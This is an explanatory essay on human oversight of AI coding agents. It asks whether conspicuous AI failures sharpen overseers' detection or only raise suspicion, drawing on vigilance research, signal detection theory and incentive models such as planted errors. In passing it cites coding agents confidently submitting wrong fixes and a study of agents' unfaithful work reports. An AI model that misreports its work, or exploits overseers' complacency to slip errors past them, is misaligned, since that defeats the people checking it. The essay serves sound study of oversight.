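# Do occasional visible AI failures keep human overseers vigilant, or only teach them distrust?

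## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer?

Human oversight of AI means having a person watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that an organisation has to assign the job deliberately, and that oversight works only if it makes harm rarer or less severe. People tend to check a mostly reliable system less over time, a problem that automation researchers have studied for decades. But every system sometimes fails visibly without anyone arranging it, and those failures might keep overseers alert, or they might only make overseers distrust the system.

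Suppose a software engineer reviews the work of a coding agent, an AI system that takes a request in plain language, then plans the changes, edits the files and runs the tests on its own. Over a couple of months the agent submits three hundred changes, all of them fine. The engineer reads the early ones line by line, but by the hundredth checks only the summary and the test results. Then a change fails its tests, and the engineer opens the code, finds the mistake and has the agent fix it. A few days later the agent submits a new payment function that charges the card twice if a payment times out and the customer tries again. Nobody wrote a test for that case, so every test passes. Does seeing the earlier failure make the engineer any more likely to catch the double charge?

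The engineer is an *overseer*, a person responsible for checking an AI system's output or actions and stepping in when they are wrong. The failed test is a *conspicuous failure*, one the overseer notices without looking for it. The double charge is a *silent error*, which looks like correct work, so people find it only by checking.

Coding agents make silent errors, and make them consistently. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) compared how often four models submitted a fix for a software bug with how often the fix passed the tests. GPT-5 submitted a fix on every run but solved the problem on 44% of them. The models and figures are now old, but the pattern is still relevant. On some tasks, an agent misread the problem in the same way on all five runs and each time submitted a plausible fix that didn't work. An overseer who treated consistency as a sign of correctness would have approved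 all five fixes.

### Three possible answers

The red mark might improve detection. The engineer would go back to reading the code, start to wonder what the tests don't cover, and catch more silent errors while approving sound work as readily as before.

Occasional visible failures might instead produce little but distrust. The engineer thinks less of the agent and sends more of its changes back for revision, whether the work is good or bad. This will stop some additional silent errors, but only because the engineer is stopping more of everything. A raw count of caught errors can therefore mislead, so psychologists separate sensitivity (how well a person can tell faulty items from sound ones) from the criterion (how much evidence the person demands before objecting).

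Or the effect might fade. The engineer reads the next few changes carefully, finds nothing wrong, and is back to skimming by the end of the week.

These answers can be true together. Fading is about how long a change lasts, while detection and distrust are kinds of change, so a failure could make someone better at spotting errors for an afternoon and less trusting of the AI for a month. Anyone who claims that a failure "made people more careful" therefore needs to say how long the effect lasted and what the extra care achieved.

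### Vigilance, complacency and trust

*Vigilance* here means, as it does in psychology, the ability to keep detecting rare, unpredictable signals over time. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli. The research goes back to 1943, when Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Their accuracy dropped steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

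*Complacency* is checking an automated system less than its real error rate and the stakes warrant. Someone can be complacent without losing any vigilance. For example, an engineer who never opens the payment function might have spotted the double charge in a minute if they had looked. Checking less is not complacent when a system rarely errs and its errors do little harm. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found complacency in both novices and experts, typically when other tasks competed with the automated one for their attention, and found that simple practice did not cure it.

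Complacency can lead to two kinds of mistake. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the automation gave no alert. A *commission error* is following automated advice that is wrong. The distinction comes from cockpits and control rooms, where alarms and recommendations are separate. With a coding agent they are hard to separate, because when the tests pass, the engineer gets no alert and may also read the result as advice to approve.

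*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later work still relies on, defines overtrust as trust that exceeds a system's capabilities and distrust as trust that falls short of them. It also considers whether a person's trust distinguishes between a system's different functions. If the goal is calibrated trust, it is not obvious that the red mark should change the engineer's trust much, since one failure in about three hundred changes is an error rate of about a third of one percent. An engineer who stops trusting the agent altogether has moved further from calibration, even if being more suspicious happens to help them catch the double charge.

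### What "seeing the AI fail" can mean

The phrase covers at least three experiences, and there is no reason to expect them to teach the same thing.

A conspicuous failure shows that errors happen, which may be a useful reminder for someone who has drifted into approving everything. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. One recalled that discovering an AI had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to verify things. But a conspicuous failure gives overseers no practice in searching for errors, because they didn't have to search for this one. It also gives them a skewed picture of what errors look like, since tests catch only the errors they cover. An engineer who sees the tests catch a bad change could even draw the wrong lesson, that the tests work and so any change that passes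 them is probably fine. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reports that experienced developers who oversee coding agents already use a similar shortcut, assuming that code is correct if it passes its unit tests (small automatic checks on separate pieces of a program).

A *planted error* is one that somebody puts into the work on purpose to test or train the person checking it. For example, the team lead might slip a faulty change into the engineer's queue. If the engineer finds it, they have practised searching and seen an example of what to look for, which a failed test does not provide. If the engineer misses it and nobody mentions it afterwards, the engineer learns nothing, though the team lead learns something about the engineer.

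A *revealed miss* is an error the overseer failed to catch and hears about afterwards. The overseer learns more about their own checking than about the machine. The engineer who reviewed and approved the payment function now learns from an angry customer that the review was inadequate. This would probably be more painful than a failed test and teach more, since it shows which check was missing. In ordinary work, overseers also tend to hear about their misses late or never. The categories overlap when an overseer misses a planted error and someone then discloses it, a combination that many training schemes depend on.

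An older experiment gives some reason to take these differences seriously. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes how 24 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. The experimenters warned every student that the aid could fail. For half of them it failed during training, raising no alarm for two faults out of ten, and after each twenty-minute block the experimenter told these students how well they had detected the faults. The other half trained with a flawless aid.

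In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly through nine faults and then gave no alarm for the tenth. Among the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. The training made no difference when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis later in the test. About three quarters of all the students followed the bad advice, in roughly equal numbers from each group.

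Both groups knew that errors happen, so that knowledge alone did very little. Students benefited from meeting a particular kind of failure and hearing how they had coped with it, but only when they faced that kind again. They had learned to watch for the alarm failing to sound, but not to doubt a diagnosis. The study is small (23 students, after one student's data were excluded), and because the training combined planted errors with feedback, it cannot show which of the two helped. One encounter may be enough, since when the aid stayed silent a second time during the test, the students who had only had the warning missed the fault 22% of the time, almost the same rate as the others. Still, failures of one function did not make these students check another function of the same aid, so a failed test might not make an engineer look for errors that no test covers.

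### Trust, checking and catching

Researchers have measured the effect of failures by asking people how much they trust the system, recording how much they check, or counting how many real errors they catch. One of these measures can't safely stand in for another, because people who trust a system less may not check it more, and people who check more may not catch more errors.

Overseers who lose trust in an AI may not check its work more. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An engineer with a deadline, for example, may distrust the agent and approve its work anyway. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the studies that had measured both and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average, so more trusting people did not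 necessarily depend on the automation more. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), writing for the US Army's aeromedical laboratory in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, still describe the match between people's stated trust and their use of automation as unclear. Trust also can't be inferred from reliance alone. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites a warning from Baltes and colleagues that a developer's acceptance of a tool's output is not a sufficient measure of trust in the tool.

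Less often, people check the AI's output and still miss the error. Most of the students who followed the false diagnosis in the life-support experiment had skipped some of the readings that would have exposed it, but about a fifth of them had called up every reading they needed and followed it anyway. Judged by their mouse clicks alone, this fifth would have looked like exemplary overseers. Dissanayake's group makes a similar distinction in its study of coding agents, between perceived oversight (how careful people think they were), behavioural oversight (what they did) and effective oversight (whether they dealt with the defect).

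A decisive study would insert silent errors into the work after a conspicuous failure, then count how many the overseers catch and how much sound work they wrongly send back. It would include a comparable group who saw no failure, and it would follow the overseers long enough to see whether any gain lasts. A study that collects only trust ratings can show that a failure reduced trust, but not whether detection improved, stayed flat or got worse. A study that records only checking shows effort, which is worth knowing, but employers and regulators care about whether overseers catch errors.

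### Why people still check, and where the evidence comes from

Coding agents in 2026 are capable enough that one might ask why a person should read their work at all. Another AI can sometimes help with the review, but recent measurements are not encouraging about AI review as a full replacement. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), models that reviewed a finished implementation barely beat chance, and the paper concludes that only whoever wrote the request can judge the result. The same experiments show the value of a human verdict, since models told only that verification had failed repaired between a third and a half of their misses in one round. In *FeatureArc* (2026), which tests agents on software features that change over successive stages, agents had more trouble noticing their errors, which is an overseer's job, than fixing them. They never noticed their own earlier error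 in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, but they fixed it in 34 of the 50 stages where they did notice.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, and Mitchell's group notes that the Act expects those people to stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on the systems. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, treats failure as an ordinary part of how agents work. It argues that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent and the remaining failures are harder to spot.

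There is little direct evidence on how a visible failure affects the overseer of such an agent. Dissanayake and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that follow a conspicuous failure with a silent one, and it dates only from October 2026. Gaube and colleagues say the conditions for effective oversight of AI are not yet understood, and they turn to older work in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. Evidence relevant to the engineer and the double charge likewise has to come mostly from studies of operators of automated aids, people searching images for rare targets, and airport screeners whose employers plant fake threats in the luggage X-rays. As in code review, errors in those settings are rare and attention is limited. But a screener knows roughly what a gun looks like, while an engineer reviewing an agent's code often cannot say in advance what form the next error will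 take.

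## How can better detection be told apart from greater suspicion?

Suppose the engineer caught five of ten faulty changes before the failed test and eight of ten after it. To tell whether this is better detection or only greater suspicion, we also need to know how many correct changes the engineer flagged as faulty in each period.

The life-support experiment has the same problem. Its miss rates alone cannot show whether students who experienced missed alarms in training became better at recognising a fault or just more willing to report one.

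Psychologists distinguish better detection from greater suspicion with signal detection theory, which came from 1950s engineering work on picking signals out of noisy channels. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who oversee AI. Gaube and colleagues also describe monitoring AI as a signal detection task.

### Four outcomes, two numbers

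An output is either faulty or sound, and the overseer either objects to it or approves it. Objecting to a faulty output is a *hit*, and approving one is a *miss*. Objecting to a sound output is a *false alarm*, and approving one is a *correct rejection*, meaning that the overseer correctly rejects the idea that something is wrong. The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs that the overseer objects to, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for sound outputs. The miss rate is one minus the hit rate, and the correct-rejection rate is one minus the false-alarm rate.

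The theory assumes that an overseer's impression of how wrong an output looks can be treated as a single number. Faulty outputs look worse on average, but some look fine and some correct outputs look odd, so the two groups overlap. The overseer objects to any output whose number is above a cut-off. In the standard version, the numbers for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width.

*Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. At zero, faulty and sound outputs look alike and the overseer can only guess. The *criterion*, written c, is the position of the cut-off, measured from the point halfway between the peaks. An overseer with a high c demands a lot of evidence before objecting, while one with a negative c objects readily. The two rates are then:

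hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ (the Greek letter phi) gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so Φ(0) is 0.5. Φ(1) is about 0.84, Φ(−1) about 0.16 and Φ(−2) about 0.023. The peak for faulty outputs is d′/2 above the halfway point, so it is d′/2 − c above the cut-off. Φ converts that distance into the share of faulty outputs the overseer objects to. The second formula does the same for sound outputs, whose peak is d′/2 below the halfway point.

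Researchers can observe the rates but not the curves, so they use the formulas in reverse. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain the method in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. Each rate is first converted to a z score, the number of standard deviations at which Φ equals that rate. d′ is the hit z score minus the false-alarm z score, and c is the average of the two z scores with its sign reversed.

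### A thousand changes

Say the agent submits 1,000 changes, of which 10 are faulty. Before the failed test, the engineer has a d′ of 2 and a c of 1. The table shows that starting point and two ways the failure might change it.

| | d′ | c | Faulty changes caught (of 10) | Sound changes sent back (of 990) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 2 | 1 | 5 | about 23 |
| Afterwards, if only more suspicious | 2 | 0 | about 8.4 | about 157 |
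| Afterwards, if better at detection | 3 | 0.5 | about 8.4 | about 23 |

An engineer who becomes more suspicious after the failure stops as many errors as one who becomes better at detecting them, but also sends back about 135 more sound changes. Before the failure, roughly one in five of the engineer's objections was justified. Afterwards, the share is one in twenty for the suspicious engineer and more than one in four for the one who detects errors better.

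The criterion, c, also fell in the last row, from 1 to 0.5, even though this engineer treats sound work the same as before. It fell because c is measured from the point halfway between the two curves' peaks, which moves when the curves move apart. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, an overview of the field, instead measures the cut-off from the peak for sound outputs, and on that scale it stays at 2. A drop in c therefore doesn't prove greater suspicion if d′ has also risen. The false-alarm rate is a safer measure.

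Overall accuracy is a worse guide, because someone who approved all 1,000 changes without reading them would be right 99% of the time. The engineer is right about 97% of the time before the failure, 84% after becoming suspicious and 98% after becoming better at detection.

### When suspicion is the right response

It is tempting to treat suspicion as the bad outcome and better detection as the good one. But the best cut-off depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. Landy derives the rule for an ideal decision-maker, which in the terms used here is:

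β = [(1 − p)/p] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm)/(value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

c = ln β / d′

Here p is the *prevalence*, the share of checked items that contain an error, and ln is the natural logarithm. β is the strength of evidence at which objecting becomes worthwhile. If β is 10, the engineer should object only when what they see is at least ten times as likely to appear with a faulty change as with a sound one.

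With 1% prevalence and equal costs, β is 99. For an engineer with a d′ of 2, the c that minimizes total mistakes is then about 2.3, which gives a hit rate of just under 10%. Out of 1,000 changes, an engineer using that c would catch about one of the ten faulty ones and send back an average of about 0.5 sound ones. By this standard, the engineer in the table, who catches five, was already far too suspicious.

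Nobody would want that engineer reviewing a payment system, where missing an error does more harm than objecting to a sound change. Moving from a c of 1 to a c of 0 stops 3.4 more errors but adds about 135 needless objections, so it is worthwhile if a missed error does more than about 39 times as much harm as a needless objection. If each needless objection wastes fifteen minutes, the threshold is roughly ten hours per missed error. Charging customers twice could easily do more harm than that, in which case an engineer who only becomes more suspicious after the failed test has done the right thing. A higher d′ would still be better, because it would stop the same errors without the wasted time.

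False alarms also do less harm if an objection only triggers a second look. Stanislaw and Todorov describe radiologists who classified the same X-ray differently, partly because they used different criteria. The radiologists were then told to go through all the images with a low criterion and re-examine the suspicious ones with a high one. A software team could do something similar, as long as somebody has time for the second reading.

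Landy notes that airport baggage screeners and radiologists face a similar conflict, since the rarity of targets favours a high criterion and the harm from a miss favours a low one. When one answer becomes much more common or more valuable, people usually move their criterion in the right direction, but not as far as they should according to the formula. One possible reason for the *low-prevalence effect*, the rise in the share of targets missed when targets become rare, is that the best cut-off given by the formula rises as p falls.

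A conspicuous failure can raise p in this formula. If a failed test convinces the engineer that 2% of changes are faulty instead of 1%, the best criterion drops from about 2.3 to 1.9 if misses and false alarms are equally bad. The hit rate rises from 10% to 17%, but d′ stays the same. So if the engineer learns only that the agent errs more often than they thought, the theory predicts that they will object more but won't get better at telling good code from bad. To raise d′, the failure would have to show the engineer what errors look like or lead them to examine the code more closely.

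Language models offer a loose parallel. *Beyond Belief* (2026) tested warnings and similar interventions against misinformation on three models. Most of the interventions changed the models' response bias more than their ability to discriminate, but a few improved discrimination, so a warning can do more than increase suspicion.

### Suspicion and sensitivity in actual data

The distinction between sensitivity and response bias changes how one interprets results. Quality-control inspectors in factories often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the usual cause is a change in response bias rather than fading attention, and remedies designed for a change in bias would fail if sensitivity were falling.

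In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person's first judgment, people rejected its advice 80% of the time if it was wrong, but also 66% of the time if it was right. The 80% rate alone would therefore make their oversight look better than it was. Counting each rejection as an objection gives a d′ of only about 0.4. This figure is rough, since it pools very different tasks and covers only cases of disagreement, but it suggests that people were mostly sticking to their own opinion.

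A criterion can also shift without a change in accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a set of sixteen words contained a particular theme. Some had no AI help, some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with AI support but got no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. However, those who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, a change that an employer who tracked only accuracy would have missed. People who knew more about the task were more sensitive, but their knowledge made no difference to their criterion. Participants were judging whether a theme was present, not whether the AI had made an error, so the experiment is not direct evidence about suspicion of AI.

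### What the theory leaves out

The theory starts with the impression an output makes on the overseer and does not cover how much of the output the overseer looked at to form it. A coding agent's change might span forty files, and the engineer chooses how many to open. Gaube and colleagues describe overseers as gathering evidence until they have enough to justify stepping in. This requires that the relevant cues are available and that the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. An engineer who never opens the payment function cannot notice the cues in it, so they never get to interpret them.

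Extra effort can look like extra skill. Suppose the engineer has a d′ of 3 and a c of 0.5 when they read a change properly, but reads only half of the changes and approves the rest unopened. Out of 1,000 changes, they catch about 4.2 of the 10 errors and send back 11 sound changes. A researcher who had only those totals would calculate a d′ of about 2.1. If a failed test then makes the engineer read everything, both figures double, to about 8.4 errors caught and 23 sound changes sent back, and measured d′ rises to 3. The engineer has stopped skipping changes but is no better at spotting errors in the ones they read. The extra reading would also look a lot like suspicion to a manager who saw only that objections had doubled.

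The customer doesn't care whether errors get caught through skill or effort, but the difference affects how long the gain is likely to last, since the engineer can go back to skipping changes at any time. Researchers therefore need to record what people opened, how long they spent on it and when they gave up, which search researchers call the *quitting threshold*. Time alone is a poor substitute for this record. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, against 28.9 seconds for those given a bare recommendation, and were not significantly more sensitive. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) also point out in *Beyond detection rate* that signal detection theory gives no clear way to interpret response times.

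The assumption that both curves have the same width may also be wrong. Stanislaw and Todorov call it particularly suspect. AI errors range from glaring to nearly invisible, so their curve is probably wider than the curve for sound work. When the widths differ, moving the cut-off can change the calculated d′ even though the overlap between the curves has not changed. Researchers can test the assumption by asking overseers how confident they are, as well as whether they approve.

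### What each answer predicts

If visible failures improve detection, overseers should catch more errors with little or no rise in false alarms, and d′ should go up. Records of their checking would then show whether they checked more of the work or spotted errors better in the parts they checked.

If failures produce only distrust, hits and false alarms should rise together while d′ stays the same, as in the middle row of the table. This can happen without any extra checking. For example, an engineer who sends back an arbitrary fifth of the changes would stop two of the ten errors, along with 198 sound changes. If the distrust doesn't affect the engineer's decisions, neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate will change.

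Real results may well fall in between. An engineer who went from 5 catches and 23 false alarms to 8.4 catches and 80 false alarms would then have a d′ of 2.4. They would be somewhat better at detection and much more suspicious.

The third possibility is that the effect fades, in which case whatever changed will drift back towards the level of a comparison group that saw no failure. Changes in hits and false alarms can show what is fading. Skinner and Giesbrecht explain that when sensitivity declines, hits fall and false alarms rise, whereas when people become more reluctant to object, both fall. Both would also fall if people went back to approving work without opening it, so the checking records are needed here too. If overseers rarely raise false alarms to begin with, the false alarm rate has little room to fall, and greater reluctance to object becomes hard to distinguish from lower sensitivity.

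Fading is especially hard to measure when errors are rare. An engineer who reviews twenty changes a day at 1% prevalence sees about one faulty change in a working week, which is too few to show whether an effect lasted the week. Even ten errors give only a rough estimate, since someone who catches half of all errors on average will catch eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time. Researchers can pool results from many overseers, although Stanislaw and Todorov advise this only for people with similar sensitivity and bias. They can also plant extra errors, but that raises the prevalence, which may change how readily people object.

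## Why do people stop checking a system that is usually right?

An engineer who read an AI's first code changes line by line and now reads only the summaries may be tired, may have other work to do, or may have decided that reading the code is no longer worth the time. A failed test could make a tired reviewer more alert, but it doesn't give a busy one more time. A reviewer who decided that reading wasn't worth the time will start again only if the failure changes that judgment.

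### Tired, or no longer looking

Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement* that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or even eliminate the decline Mackworth found in his clock watchers. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment with a similar clock, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. A failed test also interrupts the engineer, so it could sharpen their attention for a while even if it taught them nothing about the agent.

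Psychologists still disagree about what declines. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers grow more reluctant to report a signal, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found that observers become less sensitive to it. Some early researchers tried to reconcile these findings by suggesting that observers mainly grow reluctant when events come slowly and lose sensitivity when they come fast.

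Jerison and Pickett suggested in the same year that people also decide whether to look at all. A daydreaming observer reports nothing, so the totals resemble a rise in c combined with a drop in d′, as with the engineer who left half the changes unopened. Recent evidence favours reluctance and not looking as explanations for the decrement. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a study that linked it to reluctance, lower sensitivity and lapses of attention, but later studies using the same approach confirmed only reluctance and lapses.

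Tiredness cannot fully explain why the engineer checks less. Mackworth's observers had to keep up with the clock, whereas the engineer sets the pace and goes home at night. If half an hour's rest can restore the observers' performance, a decline in checking that builds up over two months must have another cause.

### Watching a machine while doing something else

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the software caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes.

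After about 20 minutes, people using software with constant reliability were detecting far fewer of its misses than people using software with variable reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people detected the misses very efficiently with either kind of software. So they were able to see the failures, but having other things to attend to stopped them from doing so.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reports on 24 adults who did the same kind of task. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The software caught 14 of them (87.5%) at high reliability and 9 (56.25%) at low reliability, which left either two or seven for the person. After the fourth block, the group with variable reliability was catching more than 80% of the malfunctions the software missed. The detection rate of the group with constant reliability stayed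 low while the automation was on. It improved when the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, but it never caught up with the other group's rate.

Variable reliability probably did not help by showing people more failures, because the software's failures were silent. When the software caught a malfunction, a red light came on, but when it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed lit and the only clue was a pointer drifting away from the middle of its meter. If the person did not react, the fault cleared after ten seconds, so people saw only the failures they caught.

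The number of failures does not explain the result either. Over the ten blocks with the automation running, the software missed 20 malfunctions in the group where its reliability was constantly high, 70 where it was constantly low and 45 where it varied. The group with 70 misses did about as badly as the group with 20, although it should have done best if encountering failures kept people alert.

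Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the advantage of variable reliability from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of *premature cognitive commitment*. People form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and that view hardens each time the device behaves the same way again. Software that keeps changing gives the view less chance to harden. If this explanation is right, occasional failures at a constant rate would do little for vigilance, because people can get as used to them as to a machine that hardly ever fails.

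The explanation fits the data, but the experiment measured what people detected, not what they thought of the software. With 24 people across four conditions, it may also have been too small to detect a modest difference between high and low reliability. The 1992 report gives detection rates and response times but no false-alarm rates, so the variable-reliability group's higher detection rate may partly reflect a greater willingness to press the button.

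### When failures are really rare

Even the better software in these experiments missed one malfunction in eight, which would be unacceptable in an autopilot. Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to real conditions in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), where the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. More people noticed the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. This was true both of people who had two other flight tasks to do and of people doing a simple vigilance task like Mackworth's. But people who had only the flight simulator's engines to monitor did equally well early and late.

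The people with all three tasks were also worse at spotting the automation's one failure than at spotting engine malfunctions without automation. This difference appeared after twenty minutes of flawless operation, and the engineer has had two months of it. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, also studied machines that seldom fail, and considered how task complexity, experience with the system and trust in it might affect how well people monitor it.

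*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, explains the lapse in checking mainly by where people direct their attention. People usually attend to their manual tasks first, because steering goes wrong at once if a pilot neglects it, while the automated task nearly always runs correctly unattended. The review argues that similar processes underlie automation bias, the tendency to accept a decision aid's output. How far someone's attention drifts depends on the person, the situation and the machine, and these influence one another over time.

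That interaction can reinforce itself. Each time the engineer skips a check and nothing bad happens, skipping looks a little safer. If the system has an error rate of 1%, an average of 99 out of 100 skipped checks can do no harm, and the one error often goes unnoticed, so it looks like another success.

Suppose the engineer now opens one change in ten and catches 80% of the errors in those changes. They will find about one error in every 1,250 changes, or one every three months at twenty changes a day. In that time the agent will have made twelve or thirteen errors. If the engineer never hears about the others and counts every unopened change as a success, they will estimate the agent's error rate at 0.08%, less than a tenth of the true figure, and their estimate will fall further if they check less.

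### What a check is worth

So far, checking less looks like a lapse. An economist would first ask what the check is worth. It pays if

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose a check costs $2 of an engineer's time and catches 80% of errors, and each error costs $100. The check then pays only if more than 2.5% of changes are faulty, since 2.5% × 80% × $100 is $2. At an error rate of 1%, the average check saves only 80 cents, so skipping it saves the employer money. If each error costs $1,000, the threshold drops to 0.25%, and at the same 1% error rate the average check saves $8, so it is worth doing.

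The rule also shows how the loop can mislead a sensible person. If each error costs $1,000, the true error rate of 1% is well above the threshold, but the engineer has inferred a rate of 0.08%, which is well below it, so skipping the check is the right decision given what they believe.

Double charges lose the company money, but the engineer may face only an awkward meeting. If a $1,000 loss to the company feels like a $20 loss to the engineer, checking is worth the engineer's while only when the error rate is above 12.5%. Most employers would try to close the gap between the two losses with incentives.

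### The contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon showed in 2025 that closing the gap gets more expensive as the AI gets better, which they call the *human-AI contracting paradox*. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) sets out a general version of Bastani and Cachon's model. An AI gives a wrong answer with probability p. A person chooses how much effort to put into checking, and more effort is more burdensome but makes them more likely to catch an error. The employer can see whether the final output is correct but not how much effort went into checking it, so it has to pay for correct output.

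When the AI is good, nearly all output is correct whether or not anyone checks it. In the running example, a check costs the reviewer $2 of effort and catches 80% of errors, so if the AI is wrong with probability p, checking raises the chance of a correct output by 0.8p. A reviewer who cares only about money and effort will check if the bonus for each correct output is at least $2/(0.8p) = $2.50/p. If p is 10%, that is $25. If p is 1%, it is $250, and the firm has to pay it on almost every output, mostly for work that the AI did. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay is proportional to the number of correct outputs, the expected payment has to grow at least as fast as 1/p as p falls.

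Suppose each error costs the firm $10,000. The table shows the firm's average cost per output, which is the reviewer's bonus plus the cost of errors that get through.

| AI error rate | Bonus needed per correct output | Firm's cost with checking | Firm's cost without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $62.50 | about $142 | $400 |
| 2% | $125 | about $165 | $200 |
| 1% | $250 | about $270 | $100 |

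At error rates of 4% and 2%, the firm does better to pay for checking. However, it is worse off with the 2% AI because the bonus rises by more than the cost of errors falls, so a firm choosing between the two would rationally pick the 4% AI. At 1%, the firm gives up on checking and accepts the errors. A check would take $2 of effort and save $80 on average, but the firm has no affordable way to make sure that the reviewer does it.

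Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists the same options for such a firm: hold back on adopting advanced AI, rely on the AI entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. It also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. The arithmetic supports this. If all the errors of the 1% AI fell in a tenth of the tasks, and everyone knew which tenth, the error rate there would be 10%. The firm could then pay a $25 bonus on those tasks alone, cutting its average cost per output from $100 to about $22.

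The model's result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that pay cannot be negative. If the firm could instead fine the reviewer $250 for each wrong output, the incentive to check would be the same, but at a 1% error rate a reviewer who checked would lose only 50 cents per output on average. Few people would accept such a contract, though the prospect of dismissal or a lawsuit works somewhat like a fine. The second assumption is that conscience and professional pride don't motivate reviewers to check. Wharton advises managers that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That is plausible, but the model cannot prove it because it is already built into the model.

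More elaborate bonus schemes don't remove the problem. Yin and colleagues show that under any scheme based only on whether outputs are correct, including random spot checks and comparisons between reviewers, the payment needed still grows without limit as p approaches zero, but the minimum they derive grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p.

One proposed solution is to plant errors. If the firm makes the AI give a wrong answer on 5% of tasks and pays the reviewer $50 for each one corrected, a reviewer who checks every task and corrects 80% of the planted errors earns an average of $2 per task (5% × 80% × $50). That is enough to make checking worth the effort, and it costs the firm $2 per task instead of about $250. The method works however good the AI becomes, but only if reviewers cannot tell planted errors from natural ones.

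### Do better systems really make people try less?

The idea that a firm might want a worse AI is older than current AI models. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020), an employer who needs a person to make an effort is more likely to leave the decision to that person and to invest less in the AI's reliability.

Some evidence from real work comes from Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed nearly 8,000 resumes. A random subset received recommendations from an AI whose quality also varied at random. Recruiters with the better AI assessed applications less accurately than those with the worse one. Those with the worse AI spent more time on the resumes, were less likely to pick the AI's candidate automatically, and improved as they learned to work with it.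 These effects came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

This is a stronger result than the economic argument needs. A rational recruiter with a better AI would try less, but a firm would normally expect the AI's extra accuracy to make up for at least some of the lost effort. Here it did not make up for all of it, so the firm would have got better assessments from the worse AI. In the flight simulator, by contrast, people whose system had constantly low reliability monitored no better than people whose system had constantly high reliability, even though they had far more failures to catch and a pure cost-benefit calculation would have had them check more. Perhaps the groups were too small to show a difference. Or perhaps recruiters, whose whole job was to judge the resumes, had more reason to notice how good their AI was than people who were busy steering.

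### When is checking less a mistake?

NASA's manual for coding aviation incidents, which Parasuraman and colleagues quote, defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to non-vigilance "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Most of the dispute is about whether the assumption is unjustified. To call someone complacent, we have to know how much checking would have been right. A missed failure does not show that the person should have been looking, because even someone who allocates attention perfectly will miss some failures.

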